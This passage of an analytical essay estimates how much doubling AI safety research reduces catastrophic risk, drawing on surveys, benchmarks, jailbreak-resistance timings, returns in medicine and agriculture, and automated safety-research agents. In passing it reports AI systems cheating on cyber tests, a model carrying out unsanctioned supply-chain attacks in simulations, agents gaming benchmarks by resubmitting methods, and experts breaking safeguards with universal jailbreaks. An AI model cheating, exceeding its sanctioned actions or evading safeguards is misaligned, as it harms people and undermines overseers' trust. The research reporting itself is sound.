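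All four rows treat safety effort as an absolute quantity, but its size relative to the effort going into making AI more capable may matter more. A reader of McAleese's post suggested that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30 to 40% a year. If it grew by 35% a year while technical safety staff grew by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers fell by 28% in three years. If r applies to that ratio, the model predicts that the risk rose by 2 to 5%. But safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 1% to 6% over the same years, so the model would predict a fall in risk if relative effort were measured by papers instead.

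### A change too small to see

If the risk was 25% in 2022 and McAleese's published totals are accurate, the risk in 2025 would be 23.2% with an r of 5% and 21.4% with an r of 10%. That fall of two to four points is much smaller than the disagreement among safety leaders in the 2026 survey, where the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

Averaging many answers helps, but not enough to reliably detect the change the model predicts. A spread that wide suggests a standard deviation of about 27 points. If 59 people had been surveyed about the risk in 2022 and 59 different people in 2025, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone would often produce a bigger change than the 1.8-point fall the model predicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, each survey would need about 3,500 respondents, three times McAleese's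 count of the whole field. Surveying the same people twice would require fewer respondents, but it would still measure only a change of opinion.

We can also learn almost nothing from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Whether the total risk by 2100 is 25% or 21%, if it is spread evenly over the years, the chance of getting through any three of them safely is about 99%.

### Everything else that changed

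Even someone who knew the true risk in both years couldn't work out r from it. Let G be the factor by which everything except safety effort changed the risk between 2022 and 2025. After n doublings of effort,

R₂₀₂₅ = R₂₀₂₂ × G × (1 − r)ⁿ

This single equation has two unknowns, r and G. Suppose the risk was exactly 25% in both years and n is 1.46. Then r could be zero with G at 1, 5% with G at 1.08, or 10% with G at 1.17. If the risk instead rose from 25% to 30%, an r of 10% would still fit, with G at 1.40.

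There is no reason to expect G to be near 1. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of government testing of the most advanced AI systems. In late 2023 the best systems completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Success rates on tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Over the same years, companies gave many more people access to AI, and governments set up new agencies to oversee it.

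A change in the estimated risk since 2022 would neither confirm nor refute an r of 5 to 10%. If the risk rose, it might have risen further without the new researchers. If it fell, new policies or a change in how companies build AI could have caused the fall. Separating these causes would require a comparison with a world in which AI advanced just as fast but the safety field stayed at 400 people.

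An analyst can still look for something measurable that ought to move with the risk, and ask whether more researchers would change it.

### Incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public record of reported incidents, listed 362 in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The safety field was growing during the same period. The OECD's separate monitor, which uses a broader, automated method, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, according to AI News.

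Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise to wider use of AI. The number of incidents per use fell by 22% if use doubled during 2025, but rose by 20% if use grew by 30%. The incident counts don't measure use, so we can't tell from them which happened. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* adds that the database's figures, including those for past years, are continually revised.

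Most of what the database records also has little to do with catastrophe. Our World in Data's examples are a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons using AI to monitor inmates' calls. Doubling the number of researchers working on how to control superhuman systems would hardly affect either.

### Benchmarks that follow capability

Safety benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, so rising scores might seem to show progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether such scores measure anything separate from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests that best captured the differences between the models. They then compared each model's capability score with its results on safety benchmarks.

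Several of the safety benchmarks were close to ability tests. The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. Anyone using TruthfulQA to track safety would have seen apparent progress whenever a company trained a stronger model, even if nobody had worked on safety. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as safety progress.

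On other benchmarks, scores tended to fall as models became more capable. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and the correlation between capability and resistance to this habit was −67%. Researchers could make real progress on such a benchmark and still see scores fall as models grew stronger. Both kinds of score, like the risk itself, reflect changes in capability as well as safety work, so the effect of safety work is hard to isolate.

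Later studies have found no general rule. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely AI agents plan long tasks on a computer, more capable models again tended to do better. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that whether a benchmark appears to measure safety or general capability can depend on how researchers score it. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, so a study with few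 models can easily mislead. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it is capable enough to help someone design a weapon.

Running the same scenarios on successive models from the same company avoids comparing results from different tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this with 40 scenarios and nine product families. The newer model's rate of misconduct was lower in five families and higher in four, rising by as much as 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Every company could draw on the same growing body of published safety research, so the differences probably come from each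 company's choices about its own models. Over a single model generation, those choices seem to matter much more than the size of the field.

### Time needed to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to defeat a company's protections against misuse with a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably makes a model answer a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, using an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours of expert effort, about 40 times as much, and required a new attack.

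Unlike many benchmark scores, this resistance doesn't seem to come from capability. When the institute compared models' results on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). It concluded that safeguards are strong mostly where companies have put effort and money into them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of the institute's team of attackers, gives examples of that investment, such as separate programs that flag harmful exchanges and extra training to resist attacks. This is good evidence that safety work can produce a measurable improvement.

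The fortyfold increase in attack time is much weaker evidence about the number of researchers. It amounts to more than five doublings, while a field growing by 21 to 40% a year grows by only 10 to 18% in six months, or about a fifth of a doubling. The companies must have got most of the improvement by directing people and money at this particular problem and deploying what they built. The number of people who worked on each system's safeguards is not public. The institute also did not name the systems, so part of the gap may be a difference between two companies. Davies reports that among the latest models, some companies' safeguards took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

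The apparent rate of progress also depends on which requests the attackers choose. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Strong protection may have spread to other areas since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

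Nobody knows how to convert hours of attack time into a probability of catastrophe, and Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". His team has broken every system it has tested, and he expects attackers to keep improving as defences do. Defences that take an expert seven hours to break could stop an amateur but barely delay a government laboratory, so a fortyfold increase in attack time might remove much of the risk from misuse or very little of it.

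Stronger safeguards can also be a sign of greater danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added protections in 2025 because their new models might be able to help with weapons development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards after it couldn't rule that out. An observer comparing 2024 with 2025 would therefore find better defences around more dangerous models.

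Attack time also leaves out the risk that an AI system will act against its developers' wishes without an attacker involved. Some recent evidence on this risk is discouraging. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

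If companies disclosed how many people worked on each system's safeguards, analysts could estimate how much doubling a safeguards team increases attack time. They could compare systems that came out in the same months and faced the same attackers, so that general advances in AI and changes in policy would affect all of them about equally, although companies that hire more safety staff may differ in other ways too. To estimate r, analysts would still have to judge how much of the total risk comes from misuse and how much of that risk is prevented when attacks take longer.

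## Measured returns to research in other fields

We can't determine r from AI safety's own record, because the field is young and nobody can observe the risk it is trying to reduce. Some other fields have decades of data on both research effort and results. Economists have mostly used these data to ask whether discoveries are taking more effort, but we can also use them to estimate the gain per doubling of effort.

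### Chips and crops

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in several American industries, defining it as the yearly percentage growth of some output divided by the number of researchers working to raise it. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

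They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. A less talented recruit on lower pay therefore adds less to the count, so their measure is closer to quality-adjusted effort than to headcount.

The best-known case in Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a computer chip to double about every two years, or grow by 35% a year. According to the paper, research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while that growth rate stayed roughly the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Other ways of counting the industry's relevant spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

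A constant r also predicts this pattern. If every doubling of accumulated work brings the same percentage gain, a field that has accumulated 18 times as much work needs 18 times as many researchers to keep improving at the same yearly rate. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply while the return per doubling stays large and steady.

The crop data fit a steady return less well. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold, but research productivity fell 52-fold because yield growth slowed by more than half. Wheat yield growth also roughly halved, but soybean yields grew about a quarter faster at the end of the period than at the start, and cotton yields nearly three times as fast. If effort grew at a fairly even pace, the return per doubling changed in the same proportions as yield growth.

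To estimate the size of the return, we can use an equation that Bloom and colleagues find broadly consistent with their evidence. Let A be the level of some output, such as yield per acre, and S the number of effective researchers. Then

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly improvement gets harder. Adding up this growth over time, and treating the starting level of A as the product of earlier work under the same rule, makes A proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. The inverse of A, such as the land needed to grow a bushel, then falls by a constant fraction with each doubling:

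r = 1 − 2^(−1/β)

This is the AI safety formula with b = 1/β. The table applies it to the working paper's estimates of β. For the crops, these estimates count only research on seeds.

| Output | β | What falls as research accumulates | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | Space per transistor | 97% |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 2.5 | Land per pound | 24% |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | Inputs per unit of output | 18% |
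| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 6.3 | Land per bushel | 10% |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6.8 | Land per bushel | 10% |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 7.2 | Land per bushel | 9% |

An r of 5% would require a β of 13.5, nearly twice the highest value here. The estimates also depend on which research is counted. Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides, raises the corn figure from 9% to 14%, because that broader effort grew more slowly while yields rose by the same amount.

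All these percentages probably overstate what research achieved. The calculation attributes the whole improvement to research, but farmers also changed what they put on their fields, and chip makers could borrow ideas from other branches of science. These industries also have good data partly because they kept improving. In their main analysis of individual companies, Bloom and colleagues include only decades in which a company grew, because they can learn little about a company's innovations when it is shrinking. That choice suits a study of how quickly returns diminish, but someone estimating r for a new field also needs cases where research made little or no progress.

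### Deaths from disease

Medicine is a closer comparison because its researchers try to reduce a harm. Bloom and colleagues found that drug companies' research effort grew by 6% a year from 1970, doubling about every 12 years, while the number of new drugs approved each year had very little trend. Each doubling of effort therefore came with a roughly similar number of new drugs, which is close to logarithmic returns.

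A count of drugs doesn't measure how many lives they save, though. Scannell, writing for the OECD, lists several other outputs an analyst could measure, including company profits, the number of patients treated and the healthy years of life they gain. These measures can diverge. When cheap and effective older drugs already exist, a new one must improve on them to be worth much, so the benefit of each discovery can fall even if discoveries are no harder to make.

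For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured results by years of life saved and research effort by the number of scientific publications. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from about 16 years to less than one.

But before the mid-1980s, research productivity on both had been rising. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first and then harder. If AI safety is where cancer research was in 1975, its next few doublings could achieve more than its last few.

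The cancer data also show how much r depends on the measure of effort. Between 1975 and 2006, all publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold, or 1.8 doublings, while publications of clinical trials rose 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings. If research cut the death rate by 30% over that period, r is 18% based on all publications and 9% based on trials. AI safety has the same problem, since its papers have multiplied much faster than its staff.

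### A doubled budget

A sudden increase in funding might offer a clearer test. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research. If doubling the effort on a disease cuts deaths by a fifth, we might expect a large effect.

But doubling a budget, like doubling headcount, increases the stock of accumulated work only gradually. Suppose that by 1998 the stock of relevant research was worth 15 years of spending at that year's level. Five more years at a flat budget would have raised it to 20. A budget that doubled in equal percentage steps over those five years would have raised it to 22.7, which is 14% higher, or less than a fifth of a doubling. Even with an r of 20%, the extra spending would have reduced deaths by only about 4%. If some of the money went to higher salaries and prices,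 the reduction would be smaller.

That cut would also take many years to appear. *How Many Life-Years Have New Drugs Saved?*, a study of drug launches, notes that a drug's use peaks 8 to 10 years after launch, and the research behind it starts long before that. A 4% fall spread over a decade or two would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes in health and medical care. A large, well-recorded expansion of research can therefore produce no clear change in national death rates, even when the research is very productive.

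Bloom and colleagues mention that a surge in researchers could also produce less than expected because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. The output of ideas may therefore grow with S^λ, where λ is less than 1. Their main results use λ = 1, with 3/4 as an alternative, at which twice as many researchers produce 1.68 times as many ideas. They expect duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more if research doubles within a year than if it grows gradually. Economists disagree about the value of λ, and one economist has considered whether it could exceed 1 because researchers help each other.

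### Comparing diseases and places

Because national trends have many causes, economists often compare diseases or places that received different amounts of research. In *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality*, Lichtenberg tests whether survival improved more for the types of cancer that saw a greater inflow of new ideas. He allows for long delays before research reaches patients and adjusts for changes in how many people each cancer affects. Improvements that help all cancer patients equally, such as better general hospital care, can't explain differences between types. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work by Lichtenberg, covering 1999 to 2013, that found a sizeable correlation between publications on a type of cancer and later reductions in deaths from it.

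*How Many Life-Years Have New Drugs Saved?* covers 66 diseases in 27 countries and adjusts for the average decline in each country and for each disease. One additional drug launched within the previous 11 years reduced the years of life lost before age 85 by an estimated 3.0%, and one launched earlier reduced them by 5.5%. The study estimates that if companies had launched no new drugs after 1981, 2.16 times as many years would have been lost in 2013.

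We can use this to estimate r very roughly. At 6% growth a year, drug research spending doubled about 2.8 times between 1981 and 2013. If those doublings account for the whole difference in years of life lost, each one cut the years lost by about 24%. This estimate combines two mismatched datasets, one on drug companies' spending and the other on launches in 27 countries. It also counts discoveries that began in universities as results of the companies' spending.

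A comparison of American communities gives a more direct estimate. *1 percent increase in local biomedical research publications reduces community's related mortality* (2022), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), summarises a study that compared local research on a disease with local deaths from it. A 1% increase in local funding was associated with 0.22% lower mortality from the disease, and a 1% increase in local publications with a cumulative 0.35% reduction over five years. These are elasticities, so they correspond to b. If they held for a whole doubling, r would be 14% for funding and 22% for publications.

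The study looked for benefits close to where the research took place. Patients near a research hospital may see better-informed doctors or join trials, which would reduce deaths there without adding much to medical knowledge. But a discovery that reaches every hospital at once creates no difference between communities, so this method misses it. The local figures could therefore be higher or lower than the effect of doubling all research on a disease.

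### How long conjectures last

Mathematical research resembles some theoretical work on AI safety, where a problem can stay open for decades and then be solved by one proof. Kwa cited data on how long conjectures take to resolve to argue that most problems have similar tractability. He reasoned that if a constant percentage of open conjectures are resolved each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, returns to effort are roughly logarithmic.

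Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a set of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Researchers at AI Impacts collected them in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The share still open declines exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years, so mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of the open conjectures each year.

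The inference gives a constant r, which differs slightly from logarithmic returns. If mathematical effort doubles every T years, the share of conjectures still open falls by 1 − 2^(−T/117) per doubling. That is 6% for a doubling time of 10 years, 11% for 20 and 16% for 30. A doubling time of 9 to 18 years would give the familiar 5 to 10%, but neither Kwa nor Bergal says how fast the number of mathematicians grows.

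A more serious gap in the argument is that the additional mathematicians may have worked on new questions, leaving about the same number working on each famous conjecture. A steady yearly rate of solution would then not show how extra effort affects progress, and doubling the effort on one conjecture might double its chance of being solved each year. Bloom and colleagues faced the same objection in economics, where a growing number of researchers might be spread over a growing number of products, and answered it by measuring research on individual products. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for conjectures.

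Bergal's curve also groups conjectures by age, so it mixes those from the eighteenth century with those from the twentieth. A test of whether more mathematicians solve conjectures sooner would check whether conjectures of the same age were solved faster in later periods. The sample contains only conjectures that people remember. Bergal notes that old ones may be better remembered if someone solved them, which would make the half-life too short, while very difficult ones may be more famous, which would make it too long.

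AI may soon make it easier to separate the effect of effort from the effect of time, because it can increase mathematical effort much faster than universities can train people. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that mathematicians used AI to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems appear to be coming faster, but METR found it hard to establish how fast they came before. To estimate r, we would also need to know how much human effort the AI work was equivalent to.

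### Twice the people, less than twice the work

A value of r from these fields usually refers to spending, publications or some other measure of work. To apply it to a doubling of staff, we need to know how much work the new staff would do, and researchers differ enormously in how much they produce.

Kyvik (1989), in *Productivity differences, fields of learning, and Lotka's law*, counted the publications of tenured staff at Norwegian universities. About 20% of the staff produced half of the output, and the most prolific half produced almost 85%. The inequality was similar in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, and it remained after adjusting for co-authorship and the type of publication.

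The less prolific half therefore produced about 15% of the output, or 0.30 times the average per person. The 2026 calculator uses Kyvik's data to discount new researchers, valuing each of their first two years at 0.30. The next table applies this to a field that grows from 1,100 to 2,200 people, with r at 5% per doubling of quality-adjusted effort. The last row adds duplication, with λ at 3/4.

| Output of the average newcomer, relative to present staff | Increase in effective effort | Doublings | Fall in risk |
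|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.77 | 3.9% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.38 | 1.9% |
| 0.30, with duplication | 22% | 0.28 | 1.4% |

If newcomers stayed at 0.30, the field would have to hire about 3,700 of them to double its output.

But Kyvik's data don't show that newcomers are this unproductive. Everyone in the sample already had tenure, so the less prolific half were established academics, many of whom may have been teaching or writing fewer but better papers. Unequal output doesn't by itself justify a discount either. Another 1,100 researchers with the same mix of more and less productive people as the present 1,100 would double the output. The discount depends on whether the field has already hired the people best suited to it, and on how long newcomers take to learn. If the field has recruited from a small circle, there may still be many excellent candidates outside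 that circle.

Publication counts may also understate how unequal researchers are. If one important idea is worth a hundred ordinary papers, the value of doubling the field depends mostly on the chance of recruiting someone who will have such an idea, and average output per researcher is a poor guide to that chance.

### Applying these figures to AI safety

Most of the estimates from medicine and agriculture lie between 9 and 24%, above the 5 to 10% that people usually assume for AI safety. There are good reasons to expect lower returns from AI safety research.

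Researchers in these fields can learn from repeated failures. A chip maker can test a design and discard it, plant breeders get a harvest every year, and doctors can compare thousands of patients who received different treatments. Safety researchers can study how current AI systems misbehave, but they can't observe a series of existential catastrophes to find out which precautions would have prevented them. If more capable systems fail in new ways, some of what researchers learn from today's systems won't help.

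Partial success is also worth more in medicine than in AI safety. A treatment that works for a tenth of patients saves a tenth of the lives at stake, but a single unsolved safety problem may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

AI companies keep releasing systems that work differently from the last, while heart disease changes little as researchers study it. Some safety work therefore becomes obsolete, and part of each year's effort goes into replacing it. The closest parallel among Bloom and colleagues' cases is crop protection research, because farmers need new pesticides as pests become resistant to the old ones.

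AI safety's small size, however, is a reason to expect higher returns. Doubling the field would take only about 1,100 more people. Cancer research became more productive in its early years, which suggests that a young field can improve as its researchers learn which questions to ask.

Someone unsure whether AI safety resembles medicine can still use the medical evidence by putting a probability on the resemblance. If they think there is a 30% chance that safety research responds to effort as medicine does, with an r of 18%, and a 70% chance that it achieves almost nothing, they should expect the next doubling to remove about 5% of the risk. Raising the 30% to 60% gives about 11%. The medical studies offer some support for the 18%, but the probability has to come from a judgement about whether researchers can learn from failures in today's AI systems how to prevent a catastrophe with later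 ones.

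## Experiments with automated safety researchers

Experimenters can estimate what an extra researcher adds by repeating the same research with more AI agents, which they can't do with human careers. An agent is a language model that plans its own steps, writes and runs code, and acts on the results. An experimenter can start five or fifty copies on the same safety problem, with the same tools and background reading, stop them after two hours or two days, and repeat the run. The amount of research labour changes while the task stays the same, so the comparison is cleaner than any that historical data on medicine and agriculture allow.

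For comparing levels of effort, *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends choosing the levels in advance and keeping the model, tools, data and scoring the same at each one. It also counts effort as a list of resources, including computing, review and human help, because a count of agents leaves most of these out. The total should include failed runs too. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), a meaningful fraction of runs produce no result, and researchers often average over only the successful ones, which makes the agents' effort look more productive than it was.

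### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
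- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read what the others had found, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

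(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one of them scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and with Petri, a tool that holds adversarial conversations with a model and rates its behaviour.

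Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark.

As a human baseline, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' results, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better.

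Anthropic does not treat the agents' and researchers' results as directly comparable, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Each researcher submitted a written proposal, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and choosing the best score inflates the result by favouring lucky measurements. A fair comparison would give the researchers 150 attempts or the agents only one. The result therefore doesn't show how many researchers an agent is worth.

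### What more hours bought

The same study also comes closer to measuring how results respond to effort. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The score is again based on the share of the gap closed, with a penalty for each behaviour that does not improve. The table shows the best acceptable score at each point. It also shows the cut in the remaining gap per doubling of agent-hours since the previous row, calculated as if the score were the share of the gap closed.

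| Time | Agent-hours | GLM score | Cut per doubling | Qwen score | Cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 | 11.19 | | 4.18 | |
| 1 day | 288 | 17.13 | 1.9% | 20.19 | 5.0% |
| 3 days | 864 | 18.25 | 0.9% | 38.66 | 15% |
| 7 days | 2,016 | 21.61 | 3.4% | 38.66 | 0% |

From the first row to the last, each doubling closed an average of 1.9% of the remaining gap for GLM and 6.7% for Qwen. These averages are close to the values people assume for r, but that means very little because each model was run only once and the return per doubling varied a lot in both runs.

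The experimenters' rules also affected where progress stopped. One GLM submission scored 48.02, more than twice the winner's score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The same check eliminated every Qwen submission that outscored the winner. A slightly looser limit on refusals could have produced a different curve from the same submissions.

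A more basic problem is that the agents could draw on years of published research, and cumulative effort should include the relevant part of it. If that part was equivalent to 10,000 agent-hours, a figure invented for illustration, then going from 24 to 2,016 agent-hours raised the total from 10,024 to 12,016, only about a quarter of a doubling. The GLM result would then imply a cut of 38% per doubling instead of 1.9%. Deriving a return per doubling from these experiments therefore requires an estimate of how many agent-hours the earlier human work was equivalent to.

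### More agents at once

Extra agents help less if they duplicate one another's work. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. However, they made only one run of each kind, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than this 6.2-point drop.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how to organise a team of automated safety researchers. Their AI agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker model. Nine agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. How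 much nine agents achieved also depended on how people divided the work. A team given distinct research directions progressed much faster and finished with a higher score than one without them, which soon converged on a few approaches.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also found that using more agents helped when investigating a model with a hidden objective. A single agent identified the objective 13% of the time. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent agents would do about as well if someone could always recognise the right answer when one of them found it, so part of the difficulty may lie in judging the findings.

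Studies of agents on tasks outside safety mostly show early gains that level off. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which uses problems from AI research, progress typically stopped after about nine hours. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but the second half of the budget improved the result on one of those three by only 1.2%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that, past a certain point, starting a new session produced larger gains than continuing an old one.

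That last finding suggests that some of the levelling off occurs because the agents lose track of their work as sessions grow longer. A newly hired person wouldn't necessarily have the same trouble, so these plateaus could understate the return to additional people. Short time budgets can instead lead to overstating the return. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents wrote training tasks for other models, and giving one agent 180 minutes instead of 45 raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time cut the remaining gap by an average of 25% per doubling, mainly because the agent could test its drafts and adjust them.

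*AIRA_2* (2026) goes further and fits a formula for performance, P, with N agents working for a time t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from the data, but the researchers required diminishing returns before they fitted the curve, so the logarithms are partly an assumption. Even if the formula is right, the share of the remaining gap that doubling N closes changes with both N and t, so r isn't constant.

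### Research without a score to raise

All these tasks have a score that the agents can try to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions without such a score, the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

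The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and settled for weak negative results. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft, the agents usually added caveats instead of rethinking the study.

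More resources would probably have made little difference. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The six days already included a 24-hour extension, which did not fix the problems in either paper. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Whether a paper counts as a success also depends on the standard used. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research, three of which were abandoned. The fourth, on detecting jailbreaks, was the only one about AI safety, and a conference accepted it mainly for its carefully reported negative results. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues'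 study suggests that the return to agent labour is high where progress is easy to score and, for now, close to zero where progress depends on judging which questions and evidence matter.

### The distance from a benchmark to a catastrophe

Chen and colleagues first published their report as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is an important limit. Their agents worked on failures researchers had already identified, in existing models, using tests the experimenters had chosen. But r concerns the chance that later, more capable systems cause a catastrophe, perhaps through a failure nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work on if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

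Even for known failures, a higher score may not mean better behaviour. When agents used a single benchmark to reduce prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but their method scored −12% and 2% on two others. Using several benchmarks produced methods that generalised better. In Petri's audits, however, most of the gain came from getting as far as the median method. The audit score for prompt injection, where lower is safer, was 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for the median method and 2.1 for the winner. Improving a median method until it is the best could therefore raise the benchmark score a lot while making the model only slightly safer.

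Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas in the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models, and found an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. In a later, more successful test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in Petri's audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, but the test covered only the ten failures, and the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge it.

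A benchmark lets experimenters notice some mistakes. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting a method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people detect. Doubling that work would make developers more confident without making the systems safer.

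Estimating r from these experiments also requires knowing what share of catastrophe risk comes from failures that agents can correct, and none of the experiments measures that share.

### When agents do half the work

If agents can do safety research, the model's E must include their work, so doubling the number of people no longer doubles E. Suppose 1,100 people do half of the research and agents do the other half. Doubling the human staff while the agents' work stays the same raises effort from the equivalent of 2,200 people to 3,300, which is 0.58 of a doubling. At r = 5%, the risk falls by 3.0% instead of 5%. At a 10% risk, one more person averts 3.4 microdooms, half the earlier figure of 6.7.

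More generally, if people supply a share s of the effort, doubling their number lowers the risk by

1 − (1 + s)^(−b)

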